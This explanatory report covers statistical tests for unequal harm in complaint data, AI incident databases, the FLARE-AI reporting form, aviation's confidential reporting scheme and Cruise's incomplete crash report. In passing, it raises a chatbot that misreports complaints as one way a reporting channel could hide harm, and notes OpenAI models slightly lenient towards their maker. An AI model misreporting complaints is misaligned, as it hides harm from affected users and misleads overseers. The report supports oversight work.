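A test can look for unequal harm without knowing the total number of users. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, compare each group's share of the reports with its share of the users. If *u* is group G's share of users, *r* is its share of reports and β is a margin chosen by the administrator, the two hypotheses are:

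- null hypothesis: *r* < β*u*
- alternative: *r* > β*u*

If women under 30 make up 10% of a lender's applicants and β is 1.5, the test checks whether they send more than 15% of the complaints.

The test only finds harm that affects some groups more than others. If a fault affected everybody alike, each group's share of reports would stay the same however many reports came in. Groups can overlap and need not be demographic. Dai and colleagues suggest grouping patients by the batch of a medicine they received, which could reveal a manufacturing fault. Similarly, grouping chatbot users by software version could reveal a bad update, as long as some people still had the old version.

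### Testing while reports arrive

An administrator wants an alarm as soon as the evidence justifies one, so they must repeat the analysis as new reports come in. Ordinary significance tests are designed for a single look at the data. Applying a test with a 5% false alarm rate at ten evenly spaced points raises the chance of at least one false alarm to about 19%, and with endless checking that chance approaches 100%. A sequential test requires stronger evidence to raise an alarm, which keeps the chance of *ever* raising a false one below a chosen limit. Dai and colleagues set this limit at 10%.

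Testing many groups also increases the chance of a false alarm. Dai and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted chance of a false alarm among the groups. With 20 groups and an overall limit of 10%, each group is tested at 0.5%. *Reported adverse events following monovalent varicella vaccination in children aged 1–12 years*, a study of VAERS reports on chickenpox vaccines, used the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected proportion of false alarms among flagged results.

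Dai and colleagues offer two ways to measure the evidence. The simpler one counts G's reports and raises an alarm when the count exceeds β*u* times the total number of reports by more than a margin for chance. The margin grows roughly with the square root of the total, while a real excess grows in proportion to the total, so a real excess eventually exceeds the margin. They tried the test with a cautious margin that is valid for any number of reports and with a narrower one that relies on a large-sample approximation.

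The other method works like a series of bets. The tester starts with £1 and stakes part of the money on each new report coming from G, at odds that would be fair if G's share were exactly β*u*. If λ sets the size of the stake, then each report multiplies the money by

- 1 + λ(1 − β*u*) if it comes from G
- 1 − λβ*u* if it does not.

With β*u* at 15% and λ at 0.4, the money grows by 34% when a report comes from G and shrinks by 6% when it doesn't. If G sends 15% of reports, the average multiplier is 0.15 × 1.34 + 0.85 × 0.94 = 1, so the tester can expect no profit, and the chance of ever turning £1 into £200 is at most 1 in 200. With 20 groups, £200 is the right threshold because it limits the total chance of a false alarm to at most 20 × 1/200, or 10%.

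If G actually sends 20% of reports, the money tends to grow, and it takes about 590 reports to reach £200. The real method takes longer because nobody knows the best stake in advance, so it has to learn λ by adjusting it after each report. Testing 200 groups instead of 20 raises the threshold to £2,000, but because the money compounds, the tester needs only about 40% more reports.

### From more reports to more harm

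A group may send more reports because it suffers more harm or because its members complain more readily. To separate the two, Dai and colleagues use the number of reports per harm, counting reports from harmed and unharmed people alike. The derivation has three steps:

1. G's share of reports divided by its share of users equals G's reports per user divided by the average for all users.
2. Reports per user equal harms per user multiplied by reports per harm.
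3. Therefore *r*/*u* = relative risk × (G's reports per harm / average reports per harm), where relative risk is G's rate of harm divided by the average rate.

If the last factor is at most *b*, and the test establishes that *r*/*u* is at least β, then

relative risk ≥ β/*b*.

In Dai and colleagues' example, no group produces more than 1.25 times the average number of reports per harm. If the test finds a group with at least 1.75 times its expected share of reports, the group's relative risk is at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4, meaning it suffers harm at least 40% more often than average.

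The weak point is *b*, which nobody can work out from the reports alone. If the true value were 2, the same result would guarantee only a relative risk of at least 0.875, and G might be safer than average. The bound also doesn't apply to groups that the test has not flagged, and a badly harmed group can go unflagged if it rarely complains.

### Results on vaccines and mortgages

Dai and colleagues applied the tests to VAERS reports of myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle) after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by sex and age and processed the reports in the order they arrived in 2021. The table shows how many reports each test needed.

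| Test | Men 18–29, β = 2 | Men 18–29, β = 3 | Boys 12–17, β = 2 | Boys 12–17, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betting | 61 (23 March) | 80 (5 April) | 241 (8 May) | 302 (15 May) |
| Counting, cautious margin | 69 (28 March) | 111 (20 April) | 530 (30 May) | 612 (6 June) |
| Counting, approximate margin | 34 (22 February) | 70 (30 March) | 256 (10 May) | 324 (18 May) |

The tests identified the groups that later research confirmed to be at risk. They identified boys later, partly because the FDA did not authorise a vaccine for 12- to 15-year-olds until 10 May. At the time, doctors were publishing individual cases, and only later analyses established that young men were the worst affected. Dai and colleagues think their method might have found this with less data.

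Some of this success depends on hindsight, because Dai and colleagues knew to look for myocarditis, though the early case studies could have prompted an administrator to do the same. They also had to estimate each group's size by multiplying separate figures for age and sex. The dates of the alarms also depend on the order of the reports. When Dai and colleagues shuffled the reports 100 times, the betting test with β at 2 raised an alarm by the hundredth report in about 80 shuffles, and the cautious counting test did so in about 20.

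Mortgages were harder. In 2021, journalists at The Markup had found racial disparities in US loan approvals even after they accounted for applicants' finances. Dai and colleagues took 2019 data on about 183,000 applicants to three large lenders, sorted them into 115 groups by race, sex and age, and tried to rediscover the disparities. They defined harm as refusal despite a healthy ratio of debt to income. Since no complaints existed, they simulated them in three ways:

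- **Mostly justified.** 90% of refused applicants with healthy finances complained, falling to 10% of those in the worst financial position.
- **Everyone.** All refused applicants complained.
- **Mostly unjustified.** 10% of those with healthy finances complained, rising to 90% of those in the worst position.

These are the betting test's averages over 100 random orderings, with the true relative risk of the first group flagged in brackets:

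| β | Mostly justified | Everyone | Mostly unjustified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 638 reports (1.70) | 519 (1.65) | 403 (1.65) |
| 1.4 | 1,542 (1.77) | 1,073 (1.72) | 718 (1.68) |
| 1.6 | 4,157 (1.82) | 2,714 (1.75) | 1,688 (1.71) |
| 1.8 | 16,425 (1.98) | 9,977 (1.89) | 4,629 (1.76) |

In the top-right pattern, most complaints did not involve the harm that Dai and colleagues were looking for, yet the test still tended to find groups with a high risk. But raising β from 1.2 to 1.8 multiplied the number of reports needed by 11 to 26. At 1.8, the betting test did not finish within 40,000 reports in one of the 100 "mostly justified" runs, and the cautious counting test did not finish in any of them. Dai and colleagues therefore recommend starting with a low β and raising it later, which their method allows without invalidating the result.

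Fast detection also risked flagging groups whose risk was close to normal. When most complaints were unjustified and β was 1.6, the approximate counting test needed only 271 reports, but the groups it flagged had an average relative risk of 1.05. One group in that simulation produced 2.7 times the average number of reports per harm, so the bound guaranteed a relative risk of only 1.6/2.7, or about 0.6.

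US law makes mortgage lenders disclose data on their applicants, which gave Dai and colleagues each group's share. Few AI companies publish anything comparable.

### When the channel loses reports

Dai and colleagues allow for groups that complain at different rates, but they do not analyse an operator that controls which complaints reach the record. This example extends their test, using invented figures, to show why that matters. Group G makes up 10% of users and sends 200 of 1,000 reports.

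| What the channel does | Reports from G | Other reports | G's share | Ratio to its share of users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records everything | 200 | 800 | 20% | 2.0 |
| Loses half of all reports | 100 | 400 | 20% | 2.0 |
| Loses half of G's reports only | 100 | 800 | 11% | 1.1 |

Losing reports evenly leaves the ratio at 2.0 and only slows detection. If 100 reports a week would otherwise arrive and half are lost, the 590 reports in the betting example would take about twelve weeks to accumulate instead of six. Losing half of G's reports alone is much more damaging, because G's share falls to 0.10/0.90, or 11%. A test with β at 1.5 will then fire only as a false alarm. Even losing 30% of G's reports would keep its share just below the 15% the test requires.

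Selective losses can also create a false pattern. Suppose G sends 100 of the 1,000 reports, exactly its expected share, but the complaint form fails half the time for everyone else. G's share of recorded reports rises from 10% to 100/550, or 18%, and the test may flag a group that has suffered no extra harm.

Deliberate deletion, an overly strict filter or a chatbot that misreports complaints could each produce these numbers. The test uses only the reports that remain, so it cannot distinguish between these causes.

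An operator can also change the result by misreporting G's share of users. If it reports that G makes up 14% of users when the true figure is 10%, the ratio drops from 2.0 to 1.4 even with a complete set of complaints. The wrong figure could be a lie or an honest estimate based on poor data. An outside administrator therefore needs an independent source for both shares, such as a survey of users.

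### What a second list adds

A second collection of reports, gathered outside the operator's control, can reveal how much the first one misses. Suppose that the company's complaint file names 200 people harmed by a fault, a charity's list names 150, and 30 people appear on both. The company's file contains 30 of the charity's 150 cases, or 20%. If it contains 20% of all cases too, the total is 200/0.20, or about 1,000:

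estimated total = first list × second list / names on both.

The two lists contain 320 different people, so about 680 others would be on neither. Statisticians call this method capture–recapture, because ecologists use it to estimate animal populations by marking animals and seeing how many they catch again. Because an overlap of 30 is small, random variation alone gives a range of roughly 700 to 1,250 for the total number of people.

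Epidemiologists have used the method on real surveillance systems. *Estimating the rotavirus hospitalization disease burden and trends, using capture-recapture methods* compared children whom researchers had actively sought out with those doctors had tested during ordinary care. Active surveillance found 486 cases, ordinary care found 244, and 127 appeared in both. From these totals, the simple formula gives an estimate of about 934 cases, compared with the 603 that at least one system found. *Enhancing vaccine safety surveillance* (2001) used the same method to link VAERS with two other studies, to see whether it could estimate how many cases of intussusception after rotavirus vaccination VAERS had missed.

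The formula assumes that being on one list does not make a person more likely to be on the other. This is often false for complaints, because people who are confident, angry or well informed tend to complain everywhere. With a true total of 2,000, independent lists of 200 and 150 people would share about 15 names. If people on one list are twice as likely as average to be on the other, the lists will share 30, and the formula will give 1,000, half the true number. People who never complain are missing from both lists and do not affect the estimate.

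The estimate can also be too high. If the company pays people who complain directly, they may see no reason to contact the charity, which shrinks the overlap and raises the estimate.

Even so, the method still works well when complaints are suppressed at random. If the company loses half its complaints this way, its list falls to 100 and the overlap to 15, but the estimate is still 100 × 150/15 = 1,000. The charity's list can also expose selective losses. Suppose 50 of the charity's 150 cases belong to group G. If the company has records of 6 of those (12%) and 24 of the other 100 (24%), its file seems to include G's cases half as often.

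That gap would not prove suppression. With lists this short, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large about one time in twelve, and G's members may complain to the company less often because they trust it less. Receipts would help settle the question. If 20 members of G had kept receipts for their complaints to the company, and its system lost half of G's complaints at random, the chance that all 20 would still be on file would be about one in a million.

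Matching lists requires names or some other identifier, which is hard to reconcile with anonymity. For example, VAERS publishes its reports without identifying details, so outsiders cannot reliably match them with another list. A trusted third party could compare the lists and release only the three totals.

### False and coordinated reports

A channel that accepts reports from anyone will accept false ones. A doctor once reported to VAERS that a vaccine had turned him into the Incredible Hulk, to show that the system would accept such a report. According to HHS, the report would still be in the database if he had not withdrawn it.

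Occasional nonsense reports barely change a group's share, but an organised campaign can distort it. If G sends 100 of 1,000 genuine reports, its fair share, then 100 false reports from people claiming to belong to G raise its share to 18%, and a test with β at 1.5 may flag the group. A campaign can also hide a real pattern. When G sends 200 of 1,000 reports, about 335 invented complaints from outside the group bring its share below the 15% threshold. This would let an operator, or its supporters, defeat the test without deleting any reports.

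Dai and colleagues give a second formula that takes false reports into account. Let *h* be the rate at which harmed members of G report, and *f* the rate at which unharmed members do, both as multiples of the average reporting rate for all users. If *h* is larger than *f* and the test flags G at β, then

share of G harmed ≥ (β − *f*) / (*h* − *f*).

When β is 1.5, *f* is 1 and *h* is 2, an alarm means that at least half of G has suffered harm. If a campaign raises *f* to 1.5, that lower limit falls to zero, and an alarm no longer shows that anyone in G was harmed. The vaccine analysis therefore started with β at 2, assuming that unharmed people in any group reported at no more than twice the average rate.

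Honest people can cause similar distortions. The CDC warns that media attention leads people to report any health problem that follows a vaccination. The tests assume that reports are independent, so they overstate the evidence from fifty people prompted by one viral post. Repeated reports of one case create the same problem. Since May 2025, the public VAERS files have included follow-up reports about events already on record, so an analyst who counted every row would count some events more than once.

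Publishing reports quickly helps people discover that others share their experience, but it may also prompt more reports. In March 2026 the FDA began displaying VAERS data on a new public dashboard. In *The FDA's New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database*, Fiscus (2026) notes that the dashboard updates daily but omits much of the detail about individual cases, and expects it to lead to more unsupported claims of vaccine injury.

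Administrators can change reporting behaviour too. In October 2026 the US health department announced a plan that includes paying doctors who report suspected side effects (Alvarado, 2026, *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting*). Scott accepts that VAERS captures only a fraction of events, but argues that the payments will raise the number of recorded injuries whether or not actual injuries increase. The effect on the share-based test depends on which groups the extra reports are about. If reports doubled in every group, the ratios would not change and detection would be faster. But if over-65s made up 30% of vaccinated people and 30% of reports, and the payments doubled only the reports about them, their share of reports would rise to 46%, a ratio of 1.5, with no change in their health.

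The best defence is to check a random sample of reports from each group. If 60% of G's 200 reports and 80% of the other 800 proved genuine, G would have about 120 of the 760 genuine reports, or 16%, and its ratio would fall from 2.0 to 1.6. The checks should rely on evidence the operator does not control, such as screenshots, receipts and letters.

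## Public databases of AI incidents

The statistical tests described above need many reports about one system, but incident databases mostly collect news stories about thousands of different systems. These databases are out-of-band, but a failure usually enters them only after a journalist has learned of it.

### Four collections that share their sources

Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in late 2018, using aviation and nuclear power as models. It opened to the public in 2020. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a larger and mostly automated monitor. The table compares both with two other well-known projects.

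| | Who runs it | Where entries come from | Who or what classifies them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Responsible AI Collaborative, a US non-profit | Articles and other documents that contributors submit | Human editors |
| AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | OECD | News articles that a company called Event Registry collects | Language models |
| AIAAIC | An independent project founded by Charlie Pownall | Public submissions and news | Its editors, using their own categories of harm |
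| AI Incident Tracker | Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) | The AI Incident Database | A language model |

In mid-November 2026, the highest incident number on the AI Incident Database's home page was 1828, slightly above the true total. Growth has sped up. Atherton (2025), one of the editors, listed 101 new incident numbers for August to October 2025 in *AI Incident Roundup*, and Atherton (2026) listed 148 for May to July 2026.

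The OECD's monitor is more than ten times as large as the AI Incident Database. Mengesha and colleagues counted 14,530 entries in it in spring 2026, and by early December its front page, OECD's *AIM*, showed about 19,565. Part of the difference in size arises because the OECD also counts "hazards", events that could plausibly lead to harm. Five of the first nine entries it listed for 2 December recorded somebody warning about AI, including Elon Musk on the risk of human extinction. The AI Incident Database would file a general warning as an "issue" and would not count it as an incident. Researchers at Georgetown University had already complained, in CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, that the projects' conflicting definitions made comparison difficult.

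MIT's tracker adds labels to the AI Incident Database's records, so agreement between the two does not confirm anything. The labels are also uncertain. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts separately classified ten incidents, and the researchers compared their answers with those of eight language models. They scored agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The two experts' agreement on the severity of harms was only 0.31. On risk level under EU law, four models agreed with the experts' joint verdict less than chance would predict. Clearer instructions brought one model, Claude Opus 4.6, up to the experts' level on all five sets of labels. But the same model had proposed those clarifications after reading the models' reasoning about the same ten incidents, and the researchers plan to check the result on other incidents.

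### From a news story to an entry

Incident 1824 in the AI Incident Database began in 2022, when a group in Taiwan started creating false dating-app profiles. Prosecutors allege that the group used voice-cloning technology to defraud more than 20,000 people of at least NT$900 million (about US$28 million). They indicted 57 people on 2 September 2026, and Taiwan's Central News Agency reported the indictments. The database dates its copy of the article 14 November, about ten weeks after the indictments.

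Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, set out what happens in between:

1. A contributor submits the article as a "report", with its address, author, date and full text.
2. An editor checks that it describes a specific event, with harm or near harm to somebody.
3. The editor asks whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. If so, the event does not qualify.
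4. The editor searches for an existing record. A later article or lawsuit about the same event becomes another report on that record.
5. For a new event, the editor writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, and names the developer, the deployer, the people harmed and the system.

The title of Incident 1824 states that the ring "allegedly" used the software, in line with the editors' policy of recording public allegations without ruling on each one. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 750 incidents in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* and concluded that some uncertainty about causes and severity was unavoidable.

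Prosecutors had already connected the victims' cases when this entry appeared, about four years into the fraud. The database only made the known pattern easier to find later.

The database's contents also depend heavily on what a small group of people happen to read. Mengesha and colleagues report that 123 named contributors supplied 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions, or 84%. Most of those contributors submit articles they come across, and some also use keyword alerts, searches, language models and Google Translate.

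### Where software makes the decisions

The OECD automates nearly all of this work. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process introduced in November 2024. Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. One OpenAI model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated. The models then label the individual articles, and the event receives the most common label. Another OpenAI model writes the title and summary from three articles, preferably from each country's highest-ranked outlets. It also decides whether the event matches one already in the monitor. The OECD does not independently verify the articles. It has evidently changed part of the process since, because its explanations in December 2026 mention a "Beneficial Use" category that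 is not in the earlier description.

This process has several documented faults. The OECD collects articles on an event for only four days, and warns that later ones are likely to appear as separate events. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for US cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 85 matching entries for 2024 and 2025. After they removed duplicates and articles about general trends, four cases remained. The monitor also has separate entries for Grok's sexualised images and for the lawsuit New Mexico filed over them.

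AI-written summaries can also present estimates as fact. For example, the OECD's entry on Grok described about 3 million images as non-consensual without giving a source. The summary misreported the evidence, but nothing suggests that the model did this to protect or damage anyone.

The OECD published error rates for the software it used before November 2024. According to the OECD's *Event Registry data*, the software found 90% of the incidents in a test, and 89% of the items it labelled as incidents really were incidents. The test contained 245 incidents and 94 other items chosen to resemble them, so the software must have wrongly accepted about 27 of the 94. Real news contains far more non-incidents, though most are easier to reject, so the test cannot show what share of the monitor's entries were wrong. The software identified the type of harm correctly only 57% of the time. The OECD has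 been relabelling these older entries with language models, but its description of the newer method gives no error rates.

Other faults are possible but undocumented:

- **Search engines and feeds.** A contributor who relies on alerts sees only the stories that a search engine returns, and journalists find many stories through social media. An operator could bury coverage of its own failures, or a ranking system could do so merely because few people click on it. No known case shows either of these keeping an incident out of a database.
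- **Partial models.** OpenAI's models help decide whether a story about OpenAI counts as an incident. Finke and Casper found them slightly lenient towards their maker when discussing bad news. They do not block such stories altogether, since the monitor lists a Dutch company's lawsuit against OpenAI as an incident. The OECD could test for a subtler bias by swapping the company names in the same articles and comparing the labels.
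- **Lost local detail.** A summary drawn from three prominent outlets may omit a fact that only a local newspaper reported.

Search advertising affects people looking for incident records. *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026) reported that a Google search for the AI Incident Database's web address returned a first page filled with companies' advertisements. This is a side effect of selling search terms, and the database still ranks well in the unpaid results.

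### Money and independence

McGregor built the AI Incident Database with help from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose original funders included Apple, Amazon, Meta, Google, IBM and Microsoft. Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance* states that its main corporate funding comes without conditions, to prevent undue influence. The Responsible AI Collaborative now runs the database on what McGregor calls a tight budget, and its hosting costs jumped in December 2025.

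To pay for upkeep, the Collaborative has sought sponsors among companies that sell advice and software for managing AI risks, offering them early access to the data and "direct input into the development of the database". These companies gain customers when AI looks risky, so their interests differ from those of AI developers, but they could still influence which incidents get attention. There is no evidence that a sponsor has changed an entry.

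The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation supports the OECD's monitor, which uses Microsoft's cloud service and OpenAI's models. The monitor again depends on companies whose products it covers, though they have no vote on what it publishes. A more immediate limit is that both databases rely on many of the same news stories, so if no journalist covers a failure, both will probably miss it.

### What a news-based record can establish

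A well-sourced entry shows that a kind of harm has happened at least once. In Incident 1585, for example, Discord's automated moderation reportedly banned more than 8,000 users over harmless images. Someone wrongly banned from Instagram could use this entry to show that this kind of failure occurs, though not that it happened at Meta.

Database entries can also give a lower bound on the amount of harm. Mengesha and colleagues argue that under-reporting is so severe that even a database with some duplicates probably gives a reasonable lower bound. The entries still need checking first, because their own search returned 85 matches but only four distinct cases. Researchers would also have to remove allegations that later prove false.

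The number of entries does not measure how often harm occurs, because the 8,000 bans on Discord count as one entry, and so does a single faked photograph. The count also depends on editors' interests. At least 15 of the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton explains that reports of AI-generated media around an election there prompted a search through older local coverage. The search preserved incidents that the international press had largely ignored, but Kosovo's share of the entries does not measure its share of the world's AI harm.

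Press attention also changes over time. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that the database's count rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that Atherton attributes part of the increase to greater media scrutiny. Atherton also told Booth that all the world's reporting covers only "a fraction of the lived realities of everybody experiencing AI harms". According to the OECD's front page, incidents have fallen as a share of AI news, which can happen even if they have not become rarer. If incident stories rose by half while all AI stories doubled, the share would fall by a quarter.

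Faults spread thinly over many users are especially likely to be missing. If each harmed person independently has a chance *p* of prompting a news story, and the fault harms *n* people, then

chance of at least one story = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Suppose that a dull fault in a benefits system harms 1,000 people, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting coverage. The chance of at least one story is about 63%. A robot that injures ten people in public, each with a 50% chance of coverage, is almost certain to make the news, although it harms only a hundredth as many people. A single story about the benefits system might look like an isolated mistake, and the chance of two or more is only about 26%. Even if two or more appear, an editor who follows the guide needs a specific event to record, and a slow decline in the quality of decisions may never produce one.

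News stories often omit the cause too. More than a third of the incidents since 2023 have no known AI developer listed. Atherton gives the example of scams on Facebook, where reporters can identify Meta's platform but not the tool that made the fake video. Two incidents involving the same tool may therefore appear in the database with nothing to connect them.

### FLARE-AI and reports from the people who find flaws

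Direct reports could reduce this dependence on the press. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, examined 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers such as OpenAI and Google, security agencies and incident databases. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. They identified five problems:

- **Finding the right channel.** Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic accept reports.
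- **Knowing what qualifies.** Some systems take only security weaknesses or only incidents, and they classify harms differently.
- **Giving useful information.** Forms range from 7 fields to 53, yet most do not ask for details developers need, such as the model's version and whether the person used it through a website or another product.
- **Reaching everyone affected.** Recipients rarely pass reports on, so someone who finds a flaw in several companies' models has to contact each company.
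- **Handling illegal material.** Most systems give no guidance on images of child sexual abuse, where possessing the evidence may itself be a crime.

Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports.

FLARE-AI, the open-source form that Longpre and colleagues built, starts with three questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form directs the person to the proper authorities and does not accept the report. Otherwise, the first two answers determine which questions follow. The full version has up to 30 fields, of which only six are compulsory. The person can download the finished report or send it to any of dozens of developers, security agencies and databases at once, in a format their software can read.

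Sending reports to several recipients through FLARE-AI would help against channel control, because the sender and the other recipients would still have copies if the developer ignored or lost a report. By default, FLARE-AI does not store reports. This protects the people who use it, but nobody at FLARE-AI can see when many people have described the same fault. A recipient would have to collect and compare the reports.

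Security researchers tried early versions of the FLARE-AI form with real flaws they had found. Longpre and colleagues fixed problems such as confusing terms and missing "unknown" options, but they have not yet measured whether the form produces more reports or faster repairs. The form is also better suited to people who know they have found an AI flaw than to someone like a borrower who does not know that software refused the loan.

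### McGregor's advice to companies and governments

McGregor concedes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (June 2026) that companies and governments have not shared their own records with the AI Incident Database in the way he had hoped.

McGregor blames companies' reluctance largely on liability. A frank internal account of how a product hurt someone is useful to engineers, but a court can order the company to give it to that person's lawyers. He points to a March 2026 verdict in which a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits pending. Companies do keep complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without being labeled "incidents". Governments have long collected data on security weaknesses, but gathering evidence that could expose powerful companies to lawsuits is politically harder.

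McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing liability. McGregor also advises governments to start with AI security incidents, label them clearly as such, and broaden the collection later.

The advice to companies might lead to more repairs, but the public would know no more than it does now. Fujitsu's support staff had internal records linking Horizon's faults across branches, but they did not help subpostmasters until a court case revealed them. A company that follows the advice could fix a fault without telling the people the fault had already harmed. Starting with security is more realistic than demanding everything at once, but it would leave out most of the failures described so far, including wrongful bans and chatbots that reinforce delusions. Some governments have begun to impose wider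 reporting duties on developers.

### Whether an entry has led to a fix

There is no well-documented case of a developer repairing a system because of an entry in one of these databases. The AI Incident Database records companies' responses, but they respond to the events, not to the database entries. One example is Facebook's account of how a network called The BL had used its services to manipulate people. The editors noted that the account described the immediate clean-up but not how Facebook would prevent a recurrence.

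An entry in an incident database is unlikely to directly affect how a company responds, because entries usually follow press coverage. By then, a company that responds to public pressure has often already done so. For instance, Anysphere corrected its support bot's false statement about Cursor after users complained on Reddit and Hacker News.

The databases may do more to prevent a second company from repeating a mistake. McGregor writes that his organisation helped lay the groundwork for the OECD's common framework for reporting AI incidents, and that the framework led to work on international standards. In August 2026, the AI Incident Database published a case study on matching past incidents to the ways organisations plan to use AI. These are signs of influence, but they don't show whether the databases have prevented accidents, because a prevented accident leaves no record. Developers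 could provide better evidence by citing an incident number when they release a fix, as software companies do with the numbers assigned to security weaknesses.

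## Reporting duties and confidential reporting to a third party

Incident databases usually rely on press reports, but the people who work with a system often notice its faults before journalists do. A body that cannot punish anyone can invite them to report confidentially, or the law can require the company to report. US aviation uses both methods, and people who propose voluntary reporting for AI often model it on aviation's confidential scheme.

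### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

In October 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and narrowly missed a ridge. United warned its own pilots but nobody outside the company. In December a TWA crew made the same mistake on the same approach, and all 92 people on board died. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* lists both flights among the events that led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

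The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, started a reporting programme in May 1975. Pilots had good reason not to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in April 1976 NASA, the US space and aeronautics agency, took over receiving the reports. NASA does not regulate airlines, and AOPA, a pilots' association, describes NASA as a buffer between the people who report lapses and those who enforce aviation rules. The FAA still funds the programme.

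NASA handles a report as follows:

1. Two analysts read it within five working days. If it describes an urgent hazard, they can send out a warning that names nobody.
2. They combine reports about the same event into one record.
3. An analyst may telephone the person who sent the report to clarify details.
4. NASA returns the top strip of the form, which carries the person's name and a date stamp, and deletes all identifying information from its own records.
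5. Reports that analysts have selected for full treatment go into a public database, and NASA destroys the originals.

NASA therefore compares reports and questions the people who sent them while it still knows their names. Afterwards it no longer has the names, so it can't reveal them, even to a court. But nobody can then ask a pilot new questions when something similar happens a year later.

Federal rules prohibit the FAA from using reports made to NASA in enforcement, except for information about accidents or crimes, according to NASA slides (2016). If the FAA learns of a violation in another way, it can still record a finding against the pilot. But it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot broke the rule inadvertently, reported to NASA within ten days and had no violation in the previous five years. The strip that NASA returns to the pilot proves that the report was made in time.

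By the end of 2023, NASA had received 2,068,784 reports, 106,087 of them in that year. It had sent 7,436 safety alerts, about one for every 278 reports. NASA cannot order anyone to act on an alert, but some alerts do lead to fixes. In 2023, for example, the FAA confirmed that two of its charts showed different directions for the same holding pattern and said it would correct them.

Like VAERS, ASRS cannot measure how often problems occur. Reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656, but this does not show that flying became safer, because the drop came when the pandemic grounded much of the country's air traffic. The waiver also gives people who fear a penalty another reason to report, so the reports may overrepresent rule-breaking. The reference article *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* warns against statistical claims based only on the number of reports.

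### Lessons from nine industries

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) compares incident reporting in nine US industries: aviation, nuclear power, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. It finds that few systems serve both learning and accountability, because people will not volunteer their mistakes to a body that may fine them. Regulators usually run the compulsory systems, while other agencies often run the voluntary ones. A regulator may also avoid asking for reports that would make its own work look bad.

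A voluntary scheme can fail even if it has an independent recipient. NASA also runs a confidential scheme for US railways, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim think aviation's scheme succeeded partly because the FAA involved the industry early. They doubt that AI companies would cooperate as readily, since the companies compete intensely and have been reluctant to share technical details. The AI industry also has almost no labour unions, whereas unions help to run some of the FAA's other schemes.

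Compulsory reporting can work if the definitions are tight. One study that Wei and Heim cite found that consumer complaints of identity theft fell by about 10% after US states made companies report data breaches to the state attorney general. But some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report thefts even when the thieves had taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by about 13%. Carmakers similarly exploited vague rules by denying that a fault was a safety defect, and one of them later issued a recall for the same fault.

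Collecting reports from several groups also helps. The longer version of the study, by Wei and Heim (2025), cites research on aircraft that hit birds and other wildlife. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the FAA's database and added information to another 7% that others had submitted. Reports of near misses are valuable too, because near misses are much more common than serious harm. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and less than 1% caused major harm.

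These lessons don't fully apply to systematic failures in AI. A pilot who nearly hits a ridge knows that something has gone wrong, but a loan applicant who is unfairly refused may not. A confidential scheme for AI would therefore depend heavily on staff who see many cases, such as helpline workers and the engineers who read complaints.

### Cruise's account of a crash

A crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 showed the risk of relying on a company's own report. A hit-and-run driver struck a woman, throwing her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the taxi tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

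Cruise reported the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, as it was required to, but its first written reports left out the dragging. On 3 October, Cruise's staff met several agencies. They planned to rely on a video of the crash to show what had happened and did not mention the dragging aloud, although more than 100 employees already knew about it. In some of the meetings, a poor internet connection disrupted the video.

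California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had learned of the dragging only from another government agency. The department obtained the full video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In November Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars. The crash injured one person, but every car had the same fault, so the omission hid a danger to many other people.

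The law firm Cruise hired to investigate blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but did not find that staff had intended to mislead them. In November 2024, however, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation. It paid a $500,000 criminal fine, on top of $1.5 million to NHTSA and $112,500 to California's utilities regulator. The penalties totaled about $2.1 million, which was small for a company of its size, and losing the permits hurt it far more.

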